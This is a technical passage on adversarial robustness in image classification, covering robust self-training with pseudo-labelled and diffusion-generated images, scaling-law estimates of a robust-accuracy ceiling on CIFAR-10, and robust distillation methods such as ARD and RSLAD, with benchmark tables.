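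Robust self-training uses the straight line as the teacher, which correctly labels new inputs at 3, 4, 5 and 6. Robust training on all six points then produces the right steps. In the simulations, 1,000 unlabelled points brought the clean error close to that of ordinary training. When the correct output was the same everywhere, so that a robust function was also a simple one, adversarial training lowered the clean error without extra data.

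Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, prove a similar result for linear regression without noise. Their three-dimensional example works out as follows with specific numbers:

1. The true weights are $(1, 0, \theta_3)$. The only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, which reveals $\theta_3$. Ordinary training picks the smallest weights that fit, $(0, 0, \theta_3)$.
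2. Suppose new inputs have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 10 along the second. The average squared error is then 1.
3. Robust training adds the perturbed input $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are $(0.5, 0.5, \theta_3)$, and the error rises to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$.
4. Robust self-training also fits both points, but stays as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions on unlabelled inputs. This gives $(10/11, 1/11, \theta_3)$ and an error of about 0.09.

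The unlabelled inputs show that errors along the second direction are serious, which the two training points alone can't show. In this setting, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its clean error.

This theory only partly describes real networks. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the subsets grew. They extrapolate that the gap would disappear with enough data. Even with 500,000 extra images, Carmon and colleagues' robust student was almost seven percentage points less accurate on clean images than the plain one. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the model can fit every perturbed example exactly, and neither is certain for pseudo-labelled photographs.

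## How much do pseudo-labelled images add to adversarial training?

In 2019, adding half a million pseudo-labelled photographs to adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven percentage points and clean accuracy by almost five. Researchers have since replaced those photographs with hundreds of millions of generated images, and the best robust accuracy is now about 74–75%. Further gains require much more computation, and one study predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%.

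### Robust self-training on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32 pictures that search engines returned for a long list of keywords. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of this collection, but most of the other pictures show none of its ten classes. Their robust self-training had five steps:

1. Remove every picture that nearly duplicates a CIFAR-10 test image. This leaves about 66 million.
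2. Train a selection network on eleven classes: the ten from CIFAR-10 and a "none of these" class, with a million random pictures as examples.
3. For each CIFAR-10 class, keep the 50,000 pictures that the selection network assigns to it with the highest confidence.
4. Train a teacher on the 50,000 labelled images with an ordinary loss, and use its predictions as hard pseudo-labels for the 500,000 selected pictures.
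5. Train a student on all 550,000 images with TRADES at 8/255, taking half of each batch from the labelled images.

The teacher is not robust, but it only has to label clean images, and ordinary training makes it better at that than adversarial training would. Its clean accuracy is 96.0%. Because of the mixed batches, the student trains on each labelled image about 100 times and on each pseudo-labelled image about ten times. This limits the influence of selection errors, which are common in some classes. Many of the "frog" and "deer" pictures show neither animal.

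| Training method | Robust accuracy under PGD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet | 57.4% | 87.1% |
| Robust self-training | 62.5% | 89.7% |

These figures are from 2019, and stronger attacks have since lowered them. Under AutoAttack, the robust self-training network has 59.53% accuracy on RobustBench, compared with the 53.1% reported earlier for TRADES. The gap therefore shrank only from 7.1 to 6.4 points.

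The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Carmon and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the labelled images alone, with the same settings as the student, and it reached 50.8% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy had fallen late in training while its clean accuracy kept improving, a problem known as robust overfitting. When they switched to the TRADES paper's settings and kept the network from the best point in training, they got 54.1%. The extra images added 8.4 points over this stronger baseline and 11.7 over the first. The student showed no robust overfitting, so the extra images also removed the need to stop training at the right moment.

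### What the gain depends on

Adding more images helped, but with diminishing returns. A random subset of 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of the full 500,000. With 40,000, the student did worse than the published TRADES network. Carmon and colleagues suspect their training settings didn't suit such a small set. They warn against extrapolating from these results because they didn't tune the settings for each size.

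Pseudo-labelled images can help even when some of them are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues repeated the relevance test described earlier, this time using adversarial training and a smaller network than their main one. The student still gained noticeably when only half the images were relevant, and when 80% were, it did about as well as with the full selected set. Entirely random images gave almost no gain but, unlike in stability training, did no harm.

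The teacher does not need many labels either. Carmon and colleagues trained teachers on random subsets of the labelled images and used the rest without labels. With 8,000 labels, the student was about as robust as the best network trained on all 50,000. With 2,000, it was only two points worse. However, the network that selected the 500,000 pictures had trained on all 50,000 labels, so the whole procedure used more labels than the teacher did. A selector trained on fewer labels would let in more irrelevant pictures, though the relevance test suggests this would do limited damage.

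Strong augmentation was a poor substitute for new images. A network trained only on labelled images had 47.5% robust accuracy, compared with 47.4% when AutoAugment was added and 51.2% when Cutout was added. The baseline suffered from robust overfitting, however, and stopping its training earlier would have helped more than Cutout did.

Pseudo-labelling also did better than virtual adversarial training, which uses the extra images without pseudo-labels. That method applies only the stability penalty to unlabelled images, so the network is trained to keep its prediction constant around each one, whatever that prediction is. With the same network design and the same 500,000 images, Carmon and colleagues' version of it reached 56.5% robust accuracy, six points below robust self-training. It trailed by three to six points across their tests, which included certified accuracy. Adding a term that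 rewards confident predictions, a common aid in ordinary semi-supervised learning, made the results worse. At the term's highest setting, a smaller network's robust accuracy fell from 53.6% to 15.4%.

This result complicates the argument that robustness needs stability and not labels, because training worked better with fixed labels from an accurate teacher. Carmon and colleagues suggest that a network in adversarial training never becomes accurate enough to learn well from its own predictions. The ordinary teacher correctly classifies 96% of clean test images, compared with 83% for the network trained with the penalty alone.

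### Separating images from labels on SVHN

Because SVHN's extra images are labelled, we can measure how much wrong pseudo-labels hurt, as with certified accuracy. Carmon and colleagues repeated the comparison with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Training images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 86.0% | 97.1% |
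| 604,000 labelled | 86.4% | 97.5% |

Adding the pseudo-labelled images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points, and replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels added another 0.4, so about 96% of the total gain required no new human labels. But the pseudo-labels were unusually accurate. The teacher mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra images, which are easier to classify than those in the main set, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the teacher is poor.

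The perturbation budget of 4/255 is half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues also tried 8/255, but training gave weak and inconsistent results. PGD was still finding new adversarial examples after 1,000 steps, so a shorter attack would have overestimated robust accuracy.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time and tested it with much worse teachers. They call it unsupervised adversarial training, although it also uses some labelled images. Its two versions differ in the loss for an unlabelled image $x$.

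With online targets, the network being trained supplies its own target:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the training step treats as constant, so the step can only move the prediction on the perturbed image towards the prediction on the clean one. This is close to virtual adversarial training, but with a full PGD attack instead of a single-step one.

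With fixed targets, an ordinary teacher first gives $x$ a pseudo-label $\hat y$, and the student then does plain adversarial training on it:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat y,\ p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big).$$

This version is almost the same as robust self-training, except that Carmon and colleagues use the TRADES loss. Uesato and colleagues also combine their two losses in a method called UAT++, which gave their best results.

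The main test used a few labelled training images and treated most of the rest as unlabelled. The perturbation budget for SVHN was only 0.01, or about 2.6/255, and the attack used 20 steps.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| UAT++ with the other images unlabelled | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

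Uesato and colleagues say that UAT++ captures over 95% of the improvement that true labels would bring. Their own figures give 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN, which is still most of the benefit. The higher percentages appear to come from dividing the robust accuracy of UAT++ by the robust accuracy with true labels, without first subtracting the baseline from each.

On CIFAR-10, fixed targets did clearly better than online ones when there were many unlabelled images, which agrees with Carmon and colleagues' result for virtual adversarial training. On SVHN, the two did about equally well.

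Uesato and colleagues trained teachers with error rates from 7% to 48% to test how much wrong labels matter. The students' robust accuracy hardly changed until the teacher mislabelled about 23% of the images. Even at 48%, the student's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of a network trained without the unlabelled images. Ordinary training was far more sensitive to wrong labels, with each extra point of teacher error lowering the student's clean accuracy by about 0.8 points. Even a wrongly labelled image trains the student to keep its prediction stable under small changes to the image, and this stability is most of what the student lacks.

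The results with 80 Million Tiny Images were less impressive. Uesato and colleagues used all the CIFAR-10 labels in these experiments, and tested the networks with both the 20-step attack and a stronger one, MultiTargeted.

| Network depth and extra images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers, TRADES without extra images | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 34 layers, 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
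| 34 layers, 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 34 layers, 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| 106 layers, 200,000 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% |

For the 34-layer network, 200,000 extra images seemed to add five points under the weaker attack but added only 0.8 under MultiTargeted, the stronger one. The 106-layer network gained 3.7 points over TRADES under MultiTargeted, but part of that gain may come from its size, since there was no 106-layer network without extra images to compare it with.

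In Uesato and colleagues' study, accuracy fell with 500,000 images, which they attribute to irrelevant images. They had chosen images by keyword and by the confidence of a network whose only classes were the ten in CIFAR-10. Such a network must assign every image to one of those classes, even a picture of a teapot, and may do so with high confidence. Carmon and colleagues' selection network had a "none of these" class, which may be why 500,000 images helped their student. The two studies also used different losses, batches and network sizes, so the selection method is only a likely explanation.

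### From mined photographs to generated images

Much of the later progress came from larger networks. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, again used pseudo-labelled photographs from Tiny Images, but trained a network several times the size of Carmon and colleagues'. With the photographs, this larger network reached 65.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost nine points more than the 57.2% it reached without them.

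A year later, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced outside photographs with generated images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, they trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then create new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. An ordinary classifier supplied the pseudo-labels. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a list of benchmark results, lists their large network at 66.1%, about the same as with real photographs. An older copy of the RobustBench table on Carlini's website lists a smaller network by the same group, trained on 100 million generated images, at 58.50%, only a point below Carmon and colleagues' network, which used outside photographs.

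In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million images from a newer diffusion model. The model generates an image of a requested class, and that class serves as the label, so no classifier is needed. The label still comes from a model rather than a person, and it can be wrong if the model generates the wrong thing. Their network reached 70.69%.

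In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues combined 300 million images from three diffusion models. They trained a student on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The student reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and is still the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The second entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack using BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

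*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest robust accuracy, 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They trained it on the images that Wang and colleagues had generated. They describe its robust accuracy as 3.9 points above the previous best, but they compare it with a network from 2023. It is 1.3 points above that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The figure is self-reported, and the network isn't among the leaderboard's top entries.

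| Work | Extra images | Source of the labels | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | Ordinary classifier | 59.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 photographs | Ordinary classifier | 65.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | Ordinary classifier | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | Class given to the generator | 70.7% |
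| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | Class given to the generator | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million generated | Class given to the generator | 75.0% |

The images account for only part of the rise of more than 15 points, because the networks and training settings changed too. Wu and colleagues' large transformer, for instance, reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000 with the same set of generated images.

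### What the training costs

Bartoldson and colleagues count the cost of adversarial training in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of classifying a batch once. An ordinary training step takes about 3: one to classify the batch and the equivalent of two to compute the weight gradients. A TRADES step takes about 27:

- 20 for ten PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a gradient for the image
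- 1 to get the predictions on the clean images, which the attack needs
- 2 to classify the clean and attacked images for the loss
- 4 to compute the weight gradients for both sets.

For the networks in their study, this comes to about $7822 \times N \times D$ floating-point operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images processed. Carmon and colleagues' student has about 36 million weights and processed 10 million images, so it took roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or 28 hours on four graphics processors. Wang and colleagues' network comes to about $2 \times 10^{20}$, and Bartoldson and colleagues report more than $10^{21}$ for theirs. The gain of 14 points since 2019 therefore took over 300 times as much computation, not counting image generation.

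Bartoldson and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the number of images it processed during training. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than Wang and colleagues' network.

Wu and colleagues trained on a Google TPU v4-256, where the large transformer ran at 3.18 steps per second. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, its 10,000 epochs took about 43 hours and covered 500 million images, the same number as for Bartoldson and colleagues' student model.

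### Why generated images can help

The generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so its images contain no new facts about what frogs or lorries look like. In the Gaussian model from the previous section, they would be useless. Suppose a generator estimates the class centre from the labelled examples, gets $\hat\theta_n$, and draws new examples around $\hat\theta_n$ and $-\hat\theta_n$. A student that averages $m$ of them, with the signs flipped as before, obtains

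$$\hat\theta_n + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2/m \text{ per pixel}.$$

As $m$ grows, the student approaches $\hat\theta_n$, the classifier obtained from the labelled examples alone. With 100 labelled examples, the student's robust accuracy would stay at 0% however many examples the generator produced. Real unlabelled examples help in this model because they come from around the true centre $\mu$.

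The averaging classifier can't benefit because it already uses all the information in the labelled examples. A deep network in adversarial training doesn't, and can be far more robust on its training images than on new ones, as the previous section showed. A generator trained on the same data instead learns how images of a class vary. Its samples fall between and around the training images, so the student has to be stable there too, and with millions of samples it can no longer succeed by memorising.

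Experiments fit this account. Wu and colleagues trained a medium-sized transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 73.6% | 94.4% |

Training the transformer only on generated images gave almost 17 points more robust accuracy than training it on the real images the generator had learned from. Clean accuracy rose by about the same amount, so the transformer had been overfitting in general, not only under attack. Transformers are especially prone to this on small datasets, and a convolutional network would probably gain less. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a convolutional network only on generated images, nearly all of which it processed just once. It reached 71.7% robust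 accuracy, a point more than Wang and colleagues' network, which was trained on both real and generated images.

Image quality also matters. Researchers usually measure it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match exactly. Bartoldson and colleagues made seven sets of images with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, partly by using fewer denoising steps in the generator. With the worst images, students began to overfit much sooner, and adding more images helped less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also describes low-quality data as limiting the benefits of scaling.

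### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, and fitted formulas that predict the result from the network's size, the number of images and their quality. One of these scaling laws is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E.$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, a measure that combines clean and adversarial performance. $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID, and are about 7.5 and 0.56 for the best generator, which has an FID of 1.65. A second formula, fitted to the same networks, gives the accuracy under a 40-step attack as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$.

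For a network like their best one, with about 365 million weights and 500 million images, the three terms are:

- 0.06 for the limited size of the network
- 0.08 for the limited number of images
- 0.56 for everything that neither a larger network nor more images can fix.

The total of about 0.70 corresponds to an accuracy of 74%, close to the measured result. Halving the second term would take 20 times as many images, or ten billion, and raise accuracy by less than three percentage points. An infinitely large network trained on unlimited images of this quality would reach only 84%. With perfect images, $E$ falls to 0.48 and the limit rises to 90%.

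The estimate extrapolates a long way, from networks with at most about 74% accuracy to a limit at infinity, and it depends on the formula used. Another of their scaling laws has $E = 0.52$ for perfect images, which the same conversion turns into 87%. Both estimates also assume the current method, and a better loss or network design could change the constants. All the networks in the fit were of a single convolutional type.

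Approaching the limit would take an impractical amount of computation in any case. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect images, which would keep 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 running for some 3,000 years.

### Attacks that also change what people see

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some perturbations within the budget change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked images and then the originals, and GPT-4 classified the attacked ones.

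The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. If they had also classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Those 727 make up about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, AutoAttack changed one picture of a horse so that people no longer saw a horse in it. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

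The finding casts doubt on the assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the right answer, at least for 32×32 images. But the match between the two figures of 90% may be partly a coincidence. People's accuracy on the attacked images was about 25% lower than on the originals, so they must also have got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. The images were hard even before the attack, and roughly three or four of the ten missing points were not caused by it.

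The 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness either, because AutoAttack altered the images to fool the network, not people. An attacker who could target people directly might fool them more often. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from only three participants, all from the research team. Removing invalid images from the benchmark would be difficult too, because the attack makes different changes for each network, so a list of invalid images for one network may not apply to another.

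### One norm, one budget, small images

Nearly all the figures above are for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the most commonly reported test on RobustBench according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). There is some evidence that the gains hold for other budgets and norms. Carmon and colleagues found that robust self-training beat TRADES at every $\ell_\infty$ budget they tried, from about 2/255 to 10/255. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, Wu and colleagues report 86.06% for their transformer, about a point above the best earlier network.

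Both tests still limit the size of a pixel-by-pixel change. A small rotation or shift can exceed either limit while leaving the image's content obvious, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that leading models remain vulnerable to such changes.

Robust accuracy is also much lower when there are more classes. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, but only 500 per class. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, also by Wang and colleagues, used 50 million generated images and has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

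It is still unclear how much extra images help with full-size photographs. The 58.6% reported for an adversarially trained EfficientNet-L1 on ImageNet has no comparison with a matching network that differs only in its use of extra images. Wu and colleagues note that transformers lead RobustBench's ImageNet table, and suggest that transformers need large amounts of data to do well. ImageNet has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so robust overfitting may be a smaller problem there and generated images may add less. Generating and training on them would also take far more computation, since a 224-by-224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

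## Can a student inherit a teacher's robustness?

A student can inherit much of a teacher's robustness even if it trains only on clean images, but this fails with some robust teachers. Students that also train on adversarial examples are more robust and depend less on the choice of teacher. A robust teacher's soft labels usually raise their robust accuracy a few percentage points above that of adversarial training without a teacher.

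### Distillation on clean images

Defensive distillation used a teacher that was not robust, so its failure did not show what a student could learn from a robust one. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training students to match the teacher's probabilities on clean images only. The teachers were a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and a WideResNet with 46 million. Most of the students were MobileNetV2 networks, which have only 2.3 million weights and suit mobile devices. The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

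| Teacher and dataset | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 40.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | MobileNetV2 | 76.9% | 38.2% |
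| Adversarially trained WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 5.5% |
| TRADES WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | MobileNetV2 | 25.5% | 1.3% |

The students of the robust ResNet-18 kept 86–90% of its robust accuracy, even though they were trained without adversarial examples. The WideResNet teachers were at least as robust as the ResNet-18, but their students kept at most 38% of that robustness, and almost none on CIFAR-100. One of these students had eight points more clean accuracy than its teacher, so it clearly had not learned to behave like the teacher.

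Students inherited robustness only when they copied the teacher closely. Goldblum and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 student from a ResNet-18 teacher, and giving the true labels a 1% weight in the loss lowered the student's robust accuracy from 38.2% to 28.4%. A 5% weight lowered it to 9.7%, while clean accuracy rose to 91.6%. Random crops and flips, which provided more images for comparing the two networks, raised a student's robust accuracy from 32.1% to 38.2%. Adding adversarial examples made on the teacher raised it by only another 0.1 points.

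Most of these students were trained at a temperature of 30, but the saturated softmax that broke defensive distillation should not arise here. The robust teachers were trained at the ordinary temperature, so a student that matches their softened outputs has logits of ordinary size. But Goldblum and colleagues report only the 20-step PGD attack for these students, and a stronger attack might lower the 38–40% robust accuracy.

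The attraction of the method is its short training time. Distilling a MobileNetV2 on clean images took about 5 hours on one graphics processor, while adversarial training took 41.

### Adversarially robust distillation

To make the transfer more reliable, Goldblum and colleagues put the attack back into the student's training. Their method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), minimises

$$\alpha t^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T^t(x)\,\|\,S^t(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\ S^t(x)\big),$$

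where $T$ is the teacher, $S$ the student and $t$ the temperature. The paper writes the student first inside the divergence. The order here is the usual one in distillation, with the teacher's output as the target. The loss has three parts:

- The perturbation $\delta$ comes from ten steps of PGD against the student. The attack raises the student's cross-entropy loss on the true label $y$.
- The first term compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean one. The student therefore learns to give the teacher's clean answer throughout the ball.
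- The second term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, which removes it, and $\alpha = 0.93$ on CIFAR-100.

The teacher only has to process clean images, so its outputs can be computed once and stored. When Goldblum and colleagues used the teacher's outputs on attacked images instead, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

ARD worked with the teachers that had failed before. A MobileNetV2 student of the TRADES WideResNet reached 50.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.9% for adversarial training without a teacher. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.6%, compared with 22.8% without a teacher, and nearly matched its teacher. ARD kept its lead on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 1,000 steps, PGD with 100 restarts and two other gradient-based attacks. None of these attacks was adaptive, and AutoAttack did not yet exist.

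ARD takes as long as adversarial training. A faster version uses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the weights, which cuts the time to about 5 hours. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, this version gave 37.1% robust accuracy, compared with 21.7% from clean distillation. Goldblum and colleagues say this beats their best clean-distilled MobileNetV2, but the one clean-distilled from the ResNet-18 had 38.2%.

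Some students were more robust than their teachers. One ResNet-18 student had 51.2% robust accuracy, while its ResNet-18 teacher had 44.5%. Much of this gain may be due to a poorly trained teacher, because in a later study a ResNet-18 adversarially trained without a teacher had about 49–51% robust accuracy under similar PGD attacks.

### What a soft label changes

The cat photograph from earlier sections shows how the two kinds of target differ. Suppose a robust teacher gives the clean photograph probabilities of 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for lorry. On an attacked copy, the student gives 45%, 45% and 10%. For cross-entropy and for the divergence above, at a temperature of 1, a training step pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target minus the output:

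| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's output | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Push from the hard label | +0.55 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Robust soft label | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Push from the soft label | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |

With the hard label, the student can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, however large its logits already are. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the logit for "cat" is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ above the one for "dog" and $\ln 6 = 1.79$ above the one for "lorry". An ordinary teacher's label is usually much closer to the hard one, like the label in the first section with 98.2% for "cat".

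The target can also change the attack. Suppose PGD could produce either of two perturbed copies of the photograph. The student gives the first copy 50% for cat, 45% for dog and 5% for lorry, and the second 50%, 10% and 40%. For an attack on the hard label, the two copies are equally good, because the probability of "cat" is the same and the loss is 0.69 for both. For an attack that raises the divergence from the teacher's label, the second copy is better, with a divergence of 0.30 against 0.06, because the teacher gives lorry a much lower probability than dog.

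### RSLAD

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, use the robust teacher's soft labels everywhere. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), first looks for the attacked image $x'$ on which the student differs most from the teacher's clean output,

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big),$$

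and then minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big).$$

ARD uses hard labels to generate its attacks, and also in its loss on clean images when it includes one. RSLAD uses no hard labels and fixes the temperature at 1. Its student did best when the loss on attacked images had five times the weight of the loss on clean images, but any ratio above one gave similar results.

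Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10, using a teacher with 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a WideResNet trained with TRADES. The next table shows each student at its best point in training and includes IAD, another distillation method.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, PGD | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
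|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 51.1% | 45.8% | 82.5% | 51.7% | 46.3% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.7% | 49.2% | 80.6% | 52.4% | 47.2% |
| ARD | 83.9% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 83.2% | 52.9% | 48.3% |
| IAD | 83.2% | 54.2% | 49.1% | 81.9% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| RSLAD | 83.4% | 55.9% | 51.5% | 83.4% | 54.8% | 50.2% |

Under AutoAttack, ARD is still more robust than adversarial training. On ResNet-18 it is no more robust than TRADES, which needs no teacher, though its clean accuracy is two points higher. RSLAD is more robust than TRADES by 2.3 points on ResNet-18 and 3.0 points on MobileNetV2, and the robustness of its ResNet-18 student is within 1.6 points of that of a teacher four times its size.

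The gains are similar on CIFAR-100, where Zi and colleagues used a larger teacher. The ResNet-18 student had 26.7% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with RSLAD, 25.7% with ARD and 23.9% with TRADES. ARD had the best clean accuracy, at 60.6% compared with 57.7% for RSLAD.

Zi and colleagues also ran black-box attacks on the CIFAR-10 students. For the transfer attack, they computed PGD examples on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

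| Training | ResNet-18, transfer | ResNet-18, Square | MobileNetV2, transfer | MobileNetV2, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 60.8% | 54.3% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| TRADES | 62.2% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 53.5% |
| ARD | 63.5% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 55.6% |
| IAD | 62.8% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 55.5% |
| RSLAD | 64.1% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 56.7% |

Transfer attacks with the Carlini–Wagner loss gave results within 0.7 points of those with PGD. Every student was more accurate under the black-box attacks than under AutoAttack, as expected if its gradients are useful to an attacker. Zi and colleagues report no adaptive attack, but their students are fixed networks with none of the features that made adaptive attacks necessary for the defences in earlier sections.

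### Longer training or better labels?

RSLAD students trained for 300 epochs and ARD students for 200, so part of RSLAD's lead could come from the longer training. To check this, Zi and colleagues trained ARD for 300 epochs and then replaced its attack and its training loss one at a time.

| Training of the ResNet-18 student | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD, 200 epochs | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| ARD, 300 epochs | 54.5% | 49.7% |
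| ARD with RSLAD's training loss | 55.0% | 49.9% |
| ARD with RSLAD's attack | 54.8% | 50.4% |
| RSLAD | 55.9% | 51.5% |

Longer training accounts for 0.5 of the 2.3 points under AutoAttack. Changing the loss alone adds 0.2 points and changing the attack alone adds 0.7, but changing both adds 1.8, more than the sum of the separate gains. Longer training doesn't close the gap for the teacher-free methods either. Over 300 epochs, TRADES reached 49.5%, and plain adversarial training fell to 44.7%.

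However, replacing ARD's loss with RSLAD's changes the labels and also lowers the temperature from 30 to 1 and adds a term for the clean image, which ARD leaves out at its usual CIFAR-10 setting. The 1.8-point gain therefore reflects all of these changes together, and soft labels may account for only part of it.

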